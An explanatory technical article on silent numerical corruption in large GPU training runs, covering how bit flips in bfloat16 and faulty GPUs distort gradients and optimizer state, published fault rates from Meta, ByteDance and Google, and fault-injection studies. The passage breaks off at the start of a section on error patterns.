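# Silent numerical corruption in large-scale GPU training, and how to tell faults from tampering

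## What silent corruption of a training run is

Silent corruption of a training run means that wrong numbers enter the training of an AI model without crashing the job or producing an error message. Training a large language model takes thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) working together for weeks or months, and each calculation starts from the results of earlier ones. When the hardware is at fault, engineers call the problem silent data corruption (SDC). *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of training runs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses the term for hardware that produces incorrect results "without triggering any hardware or software alarms". Software bugs, ordinary numerical instability and deliberate tampering can also corrupt a run silently.

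### One training step

A model is a list of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts all of them slightly, over and over, and each round of adjustment is called a step. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's training system, reports that a normal step takes about 20 seconds.

A training step begins with the forward pass, which runs a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), through the model's layers. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication. In each layer of a transformer, the standard design, Lei and colleagues count six multiplications in the attention block and two large ones in the block after it. The intermediate results are called activations. At the end, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average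 of −log *p* over the batch, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better prediction.

The backward pass then applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers to compute the gradient, which measures, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. Large runs train several copies of the model, called replicas, at once on different text, so each replica computes a different gradient. A communication step called the all-reduce adds up these gradients across the cluster and sends the sum to every replica. Dividing the sum by the number of replicas, *R*, gives the average gradient *g*.

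Last comes the optimizer, the rule that turns *g* into new parameters. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model with AdamW, as it reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Optimizers of this family keep two running averages for each parameter θ, one of the gradient (*m*) and one of its square (*v*):

*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

θ ← θ − η · *m* / (√*v* + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ are constants a little below 1, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The full rule also adds a correction for the first steps and shrinks the parameters slightly. Every replica now holds the same new parameters, and the next step can start. Periodically, the system writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and optimizer state from which engineers can restart the run.

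The all-reduce sums the replicas' gradients without checking them, so one replica's bad gradient enters the parameters of every replica. Because *m* and *v* retain a trace of each gradient, the bad one also affects later steps and is saved in the checkpoints.

### How thousands of GPUs share the work

A large model does not fit on one GPU, so each replica is spread over many. Meta combined four kinds of parallelism to train Llama 3. Data parallelism uses replicas of the model. Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers. One group of GPUs holds the first layers and the next group holds the following ones, with activations passing forward through the groups and gradients passing back. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices. To compute the product *AB*, one GPU can hold the left half of *B*'s columns and another the right half. Each multiplies *A* by its half, and the two results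 placed side by side form *AB*. Context parallelism splits a long text into chunks.

Each GPU then has an address with four coordinates. The smallest example in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* has 16 GPUs, two along each dimension. Tensor parallelism needs the fastest connections, so it usually stays inside one server. Replicas can tolerate more delay when they exchange gradients, so they can sit far apart, even in different buildings in Meta's largest clusters. The layout helps an investigator because it ties each slice of the model and each share of the data to particular machines.

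### What bfloat16 and float32 store

GPUs store these numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, a group of bits called the exponent sets the size, and the remaining bits, called the fraction, hold the digits. For ordinary values the number is ±1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127). Float32 uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the fraction, which gives about seven decimal digits of precision. Bfloat16 has the same sign and exponent bits but only 7 fraction bits, so its largest values are also around 3 × 10³⁸, but it has only two or three decimal digits of precision.

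The harm a flipped bit does depends on its position. For example, bfloat16 can hold 3.140625 exactly. Flipping the last fraction bit changes it to 3.125, while flipping the second-highest exponent bit changes it to about 5.8 × 10¹⁹. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), a fault-injection study by NVIDIA and two universities, likewise distinguishes exponent flips, which can change a value by orders of magnitude, from fraction flips, which slightly reduce precision.

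Training mixes the two formats. A GPU typically multiplies bfloat16 inputs, adds up the products in float32 and rounds the total back to bfloat16. Meta also accumulated Llama 3's gradients in float32 to keep training stable. This care is needed because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice leaves 256, while adding 1 + 1 first and then 256 gives 258. Both results are correct by the rules of the format. Unless engineers fix the order of every operation, two healthy runs can therefore differ, at first in their last digits and then by more, so a difference between runs is not by itself evidence of a fault.

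### Loud errors and silent ones

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second ByteDance study, distinguishes three ways a computation can go wrong. In a crash, the program stops abnormally, for example because it tried to read memory outside its bounds. In a detected unrecoverable error, the hardware or software finds an error it cannot repair and ends the program before the damage spreads. In SDC, there is no immediate sign that anything went wrong.

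An error is silent if nothing reports it when it happens, even if it causes a crash later. In one case, a fault corrupted the bookkeeping that assigns tokens to parts of the model, and a later line of code crashed because two arrays no longer matched in shape. That line was correct, but someone who reads only the error message will look for a bug there.

Most detected errors come from memory, which has the best protection. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores a few check bits calculated from each block of data and tests them when the data is read. According to NVIDIA's note on memory errors (2023), its ECC corrects any single flipped bit and detects errors in several bits but does not correct them. An uncorrectable error normally ends the affected application, which makes the error obvious. NVIDIA's current documentation lists single-bit correction for its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell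 generations. Some small memories on the chip have only parity, a simpler check that can detect a flipped bit but not repair it. NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, its rules for returning faulty GPUs, sets separate thresholds for ECC and parity-only memory.

Arithmetic units are harder to guard. Hochschild and colleagues (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, a Google paper on ordinary processors, observe that most system software relies on processors to stop when they fail, and that some do not. A reader's summary of the paper, *#18 Cores that don't count* (2021), explains why this is difficult to fix. Memory or a network link should return exactly what went in, so its output can be checked against its input. The right answer to a multiplication is not known until it is computed, so a full check may mean doing the work twice. Partial checks take less computation but have their own limits. ECC cannot catch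 a wrong product when it is stored in memory, because the hardware calculates the check bits from that wrong product and they match. Google also warns its cloud customers that processors with ECC in their caches can still corrupt computations undetected.

Lei and colleagues' findings from production at ByteDance are consistent with this, with one exception. They reproduced SDC from computation and from memory but found none from communication between GPUs, probably because several layers of checks protect the links. The exception was a memory fault that changed a single bit of a float32 value between the forward and backward passes. ECC should have caught it but raised no alarm. Zheng and colleagues ruled out memory as the source in their own cases and found no correlation between ECC error counts and SDC. A clean ECC log is therefore very weak evidence that a GPU computes correctly.

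### Four sources of a wrong number

Strictly speaking, only the first of the four is SDC. A hardware fault can be a lasting defect from manufacturing or wear. It can also be transient, meaning a one-off error on a healthy chip, which a cosmic ray can cause.

Software bugs can produce the same symptoms. Lei and colleagues' SDC detector once raised an alarm because the training framework had read invalid input and then written outside its allotted memory. The two computations being compared did disagree, but no chip was at fault.

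Numerical instability differs from both in that every machine does its arithmetic correctly. The cause is instead in the training setup, such as a learning rate that is too high, a bad stretch of data, or a design in which activations grow until they overflow. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), a fault-injection study on small models, attributes many training instabilities to model design, training procedure, data quality or settings, and calls hardware an underexplored cause.

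Engineers tend to suspect hardware last. Zheng and colleagues describe teams that spent days or weeks looking for bugs that did not exist. There is some reason to suspect software first, since Meta's table of unexpected interruptions for Llama 3 lists 54 software bugs and 6 cases of silent data corruption. But the table covers only errors that interrupted training, and the ratio could be quite different among errors that did not.

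Tampering is a deliberate change to code, data, hardware or numbers that is meant to harm the run. Meta has published two tables of interruptions, one for Llama 3 and one for a later run on about 32,000 GPUs, and neither has a row for tampering. This is weak evidence that no tampering occurred, because a careful saboteur would want the damage to be recorded as a software bug or as silent data corruption.

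### How often it happens

Meta's figures for Llama 3 cover 54 days on "16K" (16,384) GPUs, or 54 × 24 × 16,384 ≈ 21.2 million GPU-hours. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption (SDC), which it classed among suspected rather than confirmed hardware issues. That is one case per 3.5 million GPU-hours, or one every nine days on that cluster.

Confirmed or suspected hardware problems interrupted the run about every four hours during the same 54 days, not about every 2.78 hours as Zheng and colleagues write. Their figure is 1,296 hours divided by all 466 interruptions, including 47 planned ones for things like firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected and came every 3.1 hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to hardware. Zheng and colleagues also write that roughly 1.4% of the hardware failures were SDC, but that percentage is 6 out of all 419 unexpected interruptions,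 including those not caused by hardware.

Lei and colleagues ran their detector over 35 million GPU-hours of production training at ByteDance and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs uses 240,000 GPU-hours a day, so at that rate it would have an incident about every eight days, compared with every fifteen at the Llama 3 rate. The difference means little because both counts are small. If incidents arrive independently, the 95% interval runs from one per 1.6 million to one per 9.6 million GPU-hours for Llama 3, and from one per 1.2 million to one per 3.3 million for ByteDance. The true intervals are probably wider, since some GPUs failed more than once.

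The estimated rate of silent corruption in Meta's run on about 32,000 GPUs depends heavily on whether one counts interruptions or faulty hosts. Salpekar and colleagues list 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, under "Numerics/Silent Data Corruption", a category that also includes NaN errors (NaN, "not a number", is the floating-point code for an undefined result). They traced all 37 to seven host machines. Their overall rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day implies that the run used roughly 57 million GPU-hours, assuming the usual eight GPUs per server. By that estimate, one such interruption occurred per 1.5 million GPU-hours, but only one faulty host appeared per 8 million.

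Google trains on its own chips, TPUs, and its figures can't be converted into the same unit. *Gemini* (2023) says that SDC could be expected to affect training "every week or two", but doesn't give the chip count needed to calculate a rate. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which covers a later generation, reports that the training system repeated about 0.25% of steps on suspicion of SDC and that 6% of those repeats turned out to involve real hardware corruption. That is 0.015% of all steps, or one in about 6,700. One bad chip can spoil several steps before engineers remove it, so corrupted steps will outnumber incidents. Meta counts by device instead, and in an engineering post of July 2025 it puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, which would be around 16 chips on a cluster the size of Llama 3's.

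These figures count, at best, the cases that somebody detected. Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents showed up as visible training failures, such as an unexpected NaN. A team without the detector would have seen one case per 12 million GPU-hours and might have underestimated the fault rate by a factor of six. The detector missed at least one faulty GPU, which was found in other ways. It also raised six warnings over a month about a GPU whose fault no offline test could reproduce. The rate is also not a fixed property of the hardware. Thirteen of the 18 incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, after engineers had begun to remove the faulty GPUs.

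## How one wrong number changes the model

The harm a wrong number does depends on how wrong it is, how many other numbers it corrupts before the optimizer step, and how the optimizer responds. Most errors do little or no harm, but a few ruin the model, and an error's size is a poor predictor of which ones will.

### How far a flipped bit moves a number

In bfloat16, flipping the lowest fraction bit of 1.0 gives 1.0078, an error of less than 1%. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸, close to the largest number the format can hold. The same flip turns 1.0 into infinity and 1.5 into NaN, because the format reserves its highest exponent for them.

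Exponent flips can also shrink a number. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) state in *TrainSDC* that flipping exponent bit *j*, numbered from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest), multiplies the number by 2^(2^*j*) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. A gradient of 0.001 has the exponent bits 01110101. Flipping one of its three zeros multiplies it by 4, 256 or 2¹²⁸, and flipping any of the five ones shrinks it. Shrinking a gradient element does little damage because only that element's small contribution is lost. But gradients are usually far below 1, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping that bit, which causes the largest change, makes them larger.

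*V-ABFT* (2026), a paper on checking matrix multiplications, ranks exponent flips as catastrophic, sign flips as moderate and fraction flips as minor. An experiment in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* mostly supports this ranking. Anton Altenbernd and two colleagues trained a model of 60 million parameters for 1,000 steps on one GPU. In a random tenth of the steps, they flipped one chosen bit in the inputs of some matrix-multiply instructions. Flips in the fraction, the sign and the three lowest exponent bits made no measurable difference to the final loss. Flips in the next two exponent bits raised the loss, and flips in the top three produced NaN. By the rule above, flipping one of the three harmless exponent bits changes a number by a factor of at most 16, and flipping the next bit changes it by a factor of 256, so in this setup the damage began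 somewhere between those factors. Sign flips did less harm than the ranking suggests, perhaps because reversing the sign of one product changes a long sum by only twice that product.

### How one error becomes millions

A linear layer computes *Y* = *XW*, where *X* has one row per token and *W* holds the layer's parameters. In the backward pass, the layer receives *G*, the gradient of the loss with respect to *Y*. It uses *G* to compute *X*ᵀ*G*, the gradient for its own parameters, and *GW*ᵀ, which it passes to the previous layer.

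Suppose a fault corrupts a single element of *G*, in row *i* and column *j*. This makes all of column *j* of *X*ᵀ*G* wrong, which is 4,096 parameter gradients in a layer with 4,096 inputs. It also makes all of row *i* of *GW*ᵀ wrong. The preceding layer multiplies that row by token *i*'s inputs, so all of its parameter gradients are wrong too, about 16.8 million if the layer is 4,096 wide on both sides. The error then continues back to the first layer. A fault in the finished product *X*ᵀ*G* would corrupt only one element and spread no further.

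A wrong activation in the forward pass also spreads to all of its token's activations through the next multiplication, and to other tokens through attention. But a transformer normalizes the input of each block, rescaling each token's activations to a standard overall size. A huge value therefore becomes moderate, while the token's other activations shrink to almost nothing. In effect, the model loses one of the very many tokens in a batch.

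### Averaging and clipping

The all-reduce dilutes an error from a single replica. If one of *R* replicas has an error *e* in some gradient element, the average is off by *e*/*R*. With 100 replicas, a flip that multiplies one replica's 0.001 by 256 makes the average about 3.5 times its correct value. The 2¹²⁸ flip is too large for dilution to help. Even after averaging, it leaves a value of about 3 × 10³³. NaN isn't diluted, because any sum that includes NaN is NaN.

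Most large runs then clip the gradient. The training code computes the gradient norm ‖*g*‖, the square root of the sum of all squared elements. If the norm exceeds a threshold τ, often 1, the code multiplies every element by τ/‖*g*‖. In a model with a billion parameters whose gradients are all around 10⁻⁵, the norm is √10⁹ × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.32, so the code doesn't clip. If one element becomes 100, the norm rises to about 100 and clipping multiplies every element by 0.01. The bad element ends up at 1, still 100,000 times its usual size, while every healthy element falls to a hundredth of its correct value.

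This example also shows that the norm is insensitive to a single bad element. The element has to be about √10⁹ ≈ 32,000 times its normal size to contribute as much to the norm as all the others together. An element 1,000 times too large changes the norm too little to notice.

At the other extreme, the norm can become infinite even though every gradient is finite, because float32 cannot hold the square of anything above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The scaling factor is then τ/∞ = 0, and clipping sets the whole gradient to zero. Altenbernd and colleagues observed norms of up to 10¹⁹ and then jumps to infinity, which fits this arithmetic. They point out that one bad replica in a large cluster could discard a whole step's work by thousands of GPUs. The optimizer still moves the parameters on such a step, using only past gradients. With the constants in the next example, that update is about 92% as large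 as the previous one and points the same way, so an isolated case does little harm. A NaN norm is worse because it makes the scaling factor NaN too, and clipping then turns every gradient in the model into NaN unless the software checks for it first.

### What Adam does with a gradient spike

*Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) defined the update rule that AdamW builds on. Each update is η · *m* / (√*v* + ε), as in the formulas for a training step, where *m* and *v* are the running averages of the gradient and of its square. Because both averages start at zero, the full rule first divides *m* by 1 − β₁ᵗ and *v* by 1 − β₂ᵗ at step *t*. With the constants used here, this bias correction is negligible after about a hundred steps, so the example omits it.

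Gradients 1,000 times larger than usual occur in healthy training too. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, found spikes of up to that size in models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters. So suppose that a parameter's gradients normally have size 1, which makes *v* about 1, and that a single gradient of 1,000 arrives. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95:

*m* ≈ 0.1 × 1,000 = 100

*v* ≈ 0.95 + 0.05 × 1,000² ≈ 50,000, so √*v* ≈ 224

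update ≈ η × 100/224 ≈ 0.45 η

The corrupted gradient moves the parameter by about 0.45 times the learning rate in that step. A gradient a million times too large would move it equally far, because *m* and √*v* grow in proportion. The 0.45 is (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), a ratio that also appears in Kingma and Ba's bound on Adam's step size.

On each later step, *m* shrinks by 10% but √*v* by only about 2.5%, so each update from the spike is 0.923 times the one before. Together, these updates move the parameter about 5.8 times the learning rate in the spike's direction.

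After that the parameter barely moves, because *v* is still very large and Adam divides every new gradient by its square root. Fifty steps after the spike, √*v* is still about 62, and an ordinary gradient moves the parameter at 1.6% of its normal pace. The pace is 6% after 100 steps and 20% after 150. The spike's contribution to *v* takes about 210 steps to fall to the level of the contribution from ordinary gradients. For a parameter whose gradients all point the same way, the lost movement adds up to roughly 180 times the learning rate, far more than the jump.

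The size and duration of the effect depend heavily on the optimizer's constants. With Kingma and Ba's default of β₂ = 0.999, the first update is 3.2 times the learning rate, the total displacement is about 32 times the learning rate, and recovery takes about 6,900 steps. Huang and colleagues simulated a smaller spike with the same β₂. The running average of the gradients recovered in about 50 steps, but the average of their squares still showed the effect after 200.

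It hardly matters if one parameter in a billion behaves like this. Errors that have spread through the backward pass are more dangerous because they displace and then freeze millions of parameters together. An overflow can make the freeze permanent. If *g*² is too large for the number format, *v* becomes infinite, and decay cannot reduce it. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned clipping off, one corrupted gradient caused such an overflow and training stopped making progress.

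### How wrong real machines are

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured errors from real defective hardware. A cloud provider lent them 15 servers that had failed its tests because of SDC. They paired each with a healthy server and ran the same training job on both, using a compiler that fixes the order of every operation. Healthy servers produced identical results down to the last bit, so any difference came from the defect. The models used the Llama 3 8B architecture, with half the layers in the first experiment.

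That experiment compared the output of every attention and feed-forward block, and replaced wrong values with correct ones before the next block could use them. Twelve of the 15 servers made errors. The worst got 2.9% of its attention outputs wrong in the forward pass, while the mildest produced a few wrong values in 10¹⁵. The errors came in bursts, with long error-free stretches between them. Some were far larger than the correct value, on one server by a factor of almost 10¹³.

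In the second experiment, Ma and colleagues let errors run through a whole forward and backward pass, compared the resulting gradients with the correct ones, and then reset the parameters to their correct values. The difference never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient norm on any server. On the server with the 10¹³ errors it stayed below 2%, perhaps because many of the extreme ratios came from correct values close to zero.

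The block-level error rates are probably underestimates, because checking every block slows the server down and some defects appear only under heavy load. One server almost never produced an error in the first experiment but produced a wrong gradient at every step in the second. The three servers that had seemed free of errors also showed differences in the second experiment.

### Where an error does the most harm

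Researchers can't choose where a defective chip fails, so the other three studies injected errors. They agree that errors in the gradients passed back through the layers are dangerous, but disagree about errors in the forward pass.

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits separately in each of the 60-million-parameter model's 15 matrix-multiply kernels (programs that run on the GPU), five in the forward pass and ten in the backward pass. Forward faults caused extremely large attention scores or brief bumps in the loss, but almost never a lasting rise. Backward faults raised the gradient norm from its usual value of about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and they caused nearly all the lasting damage.

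In LLM-PRISM, Tyagi and colleagues studied permanent defects by simulating faults in the chip design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU. They collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output, such as small square patches or whole corrupted rows, and replayed them in 7,664 complete training runs of GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of which was faulty. Faults in the parameter gradients had little effect, but at comparable fault rates, faults in forward outputs and in the gradients passed back through the network crashed around 60% of runs.

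Tyagi and colleagues attribute the harmlessness of parameter-gradient faults to averaging, which divides one GPU's error by the number of GPUs, and to the smoothing in *m*. This explanation seems incomplete, because the bad gradients from a forward fault are averaged in the same way. Another reason, from the matrix algebra, is that an error in a finished parameter gradient stays where it is, while the other two kinds of error spread through the layers.

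The two studies may differ on the forward pass because the faults they examined differed in size. A flipped bit in a few multiplications corrupts a few tokens, and normalization can contain the damage. A defect that corrupts patches or rows, in some runs at every step, leaves the model with far fewer correct values.

Xia and colleagues also examined which errors fade and which last. They trained two models of about 130 million parameters and, at 1% of steps, flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 output values of one component. For each component, they recorded the largest rise in loss during training and the rise that remained at the end.

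The two rankings differed. In attention, each token has a query, which the model matches against the keys of other tokens to decide how much to take from each token's value. Errors in values and in the feed-forward block caused the largest immediate jumps in loss, but later clean steps mostly repaired them. Errors in queries and keys barely showed at first but left the largest difference at the end. A corrupted query or key changes how attention is divided among tokens, which leaves activations at a normal size but still affects the parameter updates. In the backward pass, errors in almost any component did similar harm.

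Altenbernd and colleagues saw no such lasting effect from errors in the forward pass, but their measurements were too coarse to show a small one. The losses of their clean runs varied by ±0.006, whereas those in *TrainSDC* ended within 0.0005 of each other.

All four studies used models far smaller than today's largest, and two did no averaging across machines. Averaging over hundreds of replicas should weaken moderate errors further, while infinities and NaNs would reach more GPUs. Nobody has published a controlled experiment at that scale.

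### Rare faults and persistent ones

How often a fault recurs matters as much as where it occurs. Altenbernd and colleagues injected the same fault at four different rates in 1,000-step runs. Without faults, the loss was 4.30. A fault at every step raised it to 7.38, one in ten steps raised it to 4.77, and one in a hundred raised it to 4.33. One in a thousand made no difference. A single fault lasting one step also didn't change the loss, while one lasting nine steps raised it to 4.35. The optimizer apparently recovers if there are enough clean steps between faults.

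In longer runs of 10,000 steps, the researchers injected faults lasting one to five steps into the two most sensitive kernels, about once every hundred steps. Models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters finished with losses 0.11, 0.12 and 0.08 higher than in the clean runs. This was equivalent to losing 3,000 to 4,000 steps of training, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. Repeating the steps that their detector flagged removed the difference. The researchers deliberately chose a high fault rate and sensitive targets, so these figures are a better guide to the damage one bad fault can do than to how much training a typical cluster loses.

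In LLM-PRISM, too, faults active on up to 1% of steps left the final perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) indistinguishable from a clean run's. Damage appeared from 5% upward. Overall, between 57% and 76% of runs, depending on model and number format, finished within 1% of the clean perplexity of 28.5. Among float16 runs with a fault at every step, the median perplexity was 28.6, but one run in twenty ended at 192 or above. Faults that began early in training did more harm than those that began later.

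The number format affected how runs failed. For the smaller model, 16.7% of float16 runs crashed and 11.0% finished with a changed perplexity. The shares were 26.9% and 6.3% in bfloat16, and 41.9% and 0.5% in an 8-bit format. Tyagi and colleagues rank the 8-bit format as the most resilient because the runs that finished stayed closest to the clean result, even though its runs crashed most often. For someone worried about silent damage, a crash is the better failure because it is obvious that something went wrong.

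### Capping each gradient element

Adam's long freeze comes from one oversized squared gradient in *v*, so one remedy is to cap each gradient element separately. Huang and colleagues proposed replacing *g* with a value with magnitude √(*cv*) and the same sign whenever *g*²/*v* exceeds a limit *c*. With *c* = 100, no gradient element can exceed about ten times its usual size. In the worked example, this cap reduces the displacement only from 5.8 to about 5 learning rates, but it shortens the freeze from about 210 steps to about 30.

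Researchers at Amazon tried such caps on 12 defective servers. At a high learning rate and without caps, five servers ended with a loss more than 0.5% above a healthy server's, and one of the five diverged. With *c* = 100, only one server was that much worse, by 0.83%, but the healthy server's loss rose slightly. A fixed cap for all elements worked less well. Two of the three values they tried still allowed a run to diverge, and the strictest prevented divergence but raised the healthy server's loss from 2.61 to 2.67.

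On one server, a model with wider layers produced NaN under every setting of the cap on gradient size. The cap cannot prevent a NaN that arises before it is applied, in the forward pass or while the GPU is computing the gradient. Skipping the steps with NaN did not stop training from eventually diverging, because very large gradients kept appearing between those steps.

The same experiments support the arithmetic about β₂. Raising β₂ from 0.95 to 0.999 increased the largest loss gap between defective and healthy servers from 0.17% to 3.08%. The higher value also made training less stable on the healthy server, so the slow decay of *v* may not fully explain the increase.

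### Normal loss, different model

A training run can have a normal loss curve and still end with different weights from a fault-free run. In their third experiment, Ma et al. let errors accumulate over 2,500 steps. The loss curves of the defective servers matched the healthy server's, but their parameters moved steadily away from the correct values. One server made no error until about step 450, and then its parameters began to drift quickly. Most servers drifted at similar speeds even though their error rates differed by many orders of magnitude. Ma et al. infer that an error only pushes the run onto another path, and the shape of the loss surface then drives the two paths apart. Altenbernd et al. and Tyagi et al. also found parameters drifting in runs whose loss looked normal.

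Harmless rounding differences can also make the weights of two runs diverge, so different weights are not necessarily worse, and the drift has to be judged by what the model does. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on six multiple-choice tasks on each server and, for comparison, repeated the training on a healthy server with the data in a different order. On a set of mathematics questions, reordering the data changed 57% of the answers, while no defective server changed more than 42%. Reordering also changed more answers on most of the other tasks, but not on ScienceQA, where six defective servers changed more answers than reordering did, up to 21.5% against 14.6%. All six nevertheless scored higher than the healthy server.

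The exception was a server labelled Node 6, whose models scored 0% on two of the six tasks, where the original model had scored 56% and 74%. Even guessing would have earned some points, so these models had presumably stopped giving valid answers. Ma and colleagues traced one of the two failures to a loss spike near the end of training, which left the model no time to recover. Models trained on two other servers had spikes midway through training on the same task and ended up fine. Node 6 was one of the milder cases by every earlier measure, with a gradient error of at most 0.4%. The server with the largest gradient error, 5.1%, produced normal models on all six tasks.

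Smaller changes in behavior can occur without any such warning. Xia and colleagues corrupted ten values at a time while training a model with the Llama 3.2 1B design. Compared with a clean run, the final loss was only 0.017 higher and the weights differed by 0.69%, but the model's top prediction for the next token differed at 5.8% of positions. With their protection scheme switched on, it differed at 0.9%.

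Tyagi and colleagues also found signs of lost ability. Some of their larger GPT-2 models had nearly normal perplexity but scored below the clean baseline on tests of filling in missing words in children's books and resolving ambiguous pronouns. They found that perplexity varies by about 1% between clean runs, but they give no such range for the test scores. In the Mistral experiments, changing only the data order altered many answers, so without that range it is hard to say how much of the drop came from the faults.

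## How faulty GPUs produce wrong numbers

Most confirmed cases of silent corruption in GPU training come from a lasting defect in a single GPU, often one that computes correctly nearly all the time. The best evidence is in the two ByteDance studies of 2026 and Amazon's experiments on defective servers.

### From a defect to a wrong bit

A chip computes by passing voltages through chains of transistors, and a clock sets when it reads the result, more than a billion times a second. A defect can leave a wire stuck at 0 or 1. It can also slow a signal down, so that the chip reads the result before it has settled. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability* traces silent data corruption (SDC) to such timing violations, to ageing and to marginal defects that standard tests miss. It summarizes a white paper from the Open Compute Project, an industry group, co-written by engineers from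 NVIDIA, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

Whether a defect causes an error depends partly on the data. A wire stuck at 0 has no effect when it should carry a 0, and a slow wire matters only in calculations that depend on its signal arriving on time. In binary, adding 1 to 0100 changes one digit, but adding 1 to 0111 sends a carry through three positions, which takes longer in a simple adder, so a slow circuit may get the first sum right and the second wrong. Heat and supply voltage also affect signal speed, so the same sum can come out right one moment and wrong the next. Meta reports that silent faults depend on voltage, clock frequency, temperature and age as well as on the data.

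CPUs have the same problem. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) described errors at Facebook that the processors' own error reporting missed and that could take months to debug.

### When the faults appear

Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs and tracked when each confirmed case at ByteDance first appeared. Burn-in tests before deployment caught 25%. Another 25% appeared within two months of deployment, 10% within six months and 40% after around a year. It is unclear how many devices these percentages are based on, since 25% of 23 is not a whole number, but they would fit 20 or 40.

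Once a GPU started to make errors, its error rate usually rose. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the hardware degrades with use. The vendor's analysis suggested that heavy computation puts electrical stress on the circuits and gradually changes their resistance. An increase in resistance would fit a timing fault because it slows signals, but the study reports no measurements of the change.

A GPU that rarely makes errors could have left the factory defective and gone unnoticed for a year, so a fault may have begun long before it was first noticed. The rising error rates are better evidence of ageing. Ma and colleagues also confirmed that some of their 15 defective servers were healthy at first and began to fail the provider's checks after use in training. But neither study reports how many GPUs of each age were in service, so nobody can calculate from them whether a year-old GPU is more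 likely to fail than a new one.

### Permanent and transient faults

Every SDC incident that Lei and colleagues detected was reproducible on the same GPU, although the time between errors ranged from seconds to days, so they classify all the faults as permanent. Their detector compares two executions of the same calculation, so it should also have flagged a one-off error on a healthy chip. But 13 faulty GPUs is a small sample. If a fifth of all cases were transient, a sample of that size would still contain none about 5% of the time.

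Meta's engineers also estimate that transient bit flips are much rarer than silent corruption, at about one fault per million devices compared with one per thousand. Their post gives no time period for either number, so the comparison is rough. Silent errors from transient flips may be rarer still, because many flips strike memory, where ECC can repair them.

A permanent fault can show no symptoms for weeks. One of ByteDance's GPUs failed a diagnostic test with a memory fault, then passed every offline test immediately after a reboot. A month later it corrupted a training run again, and the diagnostic tool reported the same fault. Passing a test just after a reboot is therefore poor evidence that a suspect machine is healthy.

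### Which calculations go wrong

Zheng and colleagues recorded the operation in which each of the 23 GPUs first failed. Their percentages correspond to four GPUs for matrix multiplication, four for mixture-of-experts layers (which send each token to a few of many sub-networks) and three for attention. Another six operations account for two GPUs each, including normalization, averaging and scatter, which writes values to computed positions. At least six GPUs therefore first failed in operations that don't multiply matrices.

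NVIDIA GPUs have CUDA cores, which work on individual numbers, and tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers. Zheng and colleagues tested four of the defective GPUs in several number formats. On the CUDA cores, three gave wrong results in float32 and three in float64, a 64-bit format. Two of the four also failed on the tensor cores, in 8-bit integers and in TF32, a shortened version of float32. None failed in bfloat16 or float16, the formats most training uses for matrix multiplication.

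Whether a faulty GPU makes errors can also depend on the magnitude of the input values. Of three GPUs that multiplied float32 matrices with values in different ranges, two made errors in every range and one only in certain ranges. The errors on one GPU were smaller than 0.001, which later calculations could easily absorb, while those on another were on the order of 10,000.

Even an input that can trigger the fault does not always do so. On one defective GPU, Lei and colleagues ran nanoGPT, a small language-model training program, 50 times with identical settings, and the loss diverged in only one run. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated that multiplication about 920,000 times. The GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity when the correct answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰. They estimate the error rate at 2 × 10⁻⁹. This is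 presumably the rate per output number rather than per multiplication, because even three faulty multiplications in 920,000 would be a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

Zheng and colleagues tested a wider range of GPUs by replaying the computations that had triggered the alarm and counting how often the result was wrong. The error rate ranged from 100% on the worst GPUs to 0.000001%, or one replay in 100 million. On two GPUs, adding code to record intermediate values made errors less frequent, apparently because it changed the computation's timing.

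The usual monitoring data looked the same on these GPUs as on healthy ones, including ECC counts, hardware exceptions, performance counters, status registers, clock speeds and temperatures. The one exception in the study was a GPU that got every float64 multiplication wrong and took 50 times longer than normal to do it. Training rarely uses float64, so engineers might never see that slowdown during a run.

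### Regular patterns in the output

Lei and colleagues studied eight faulty machines that were still available. Three failed in matrix multiplication, three in attention, one in normalization and one in memory.

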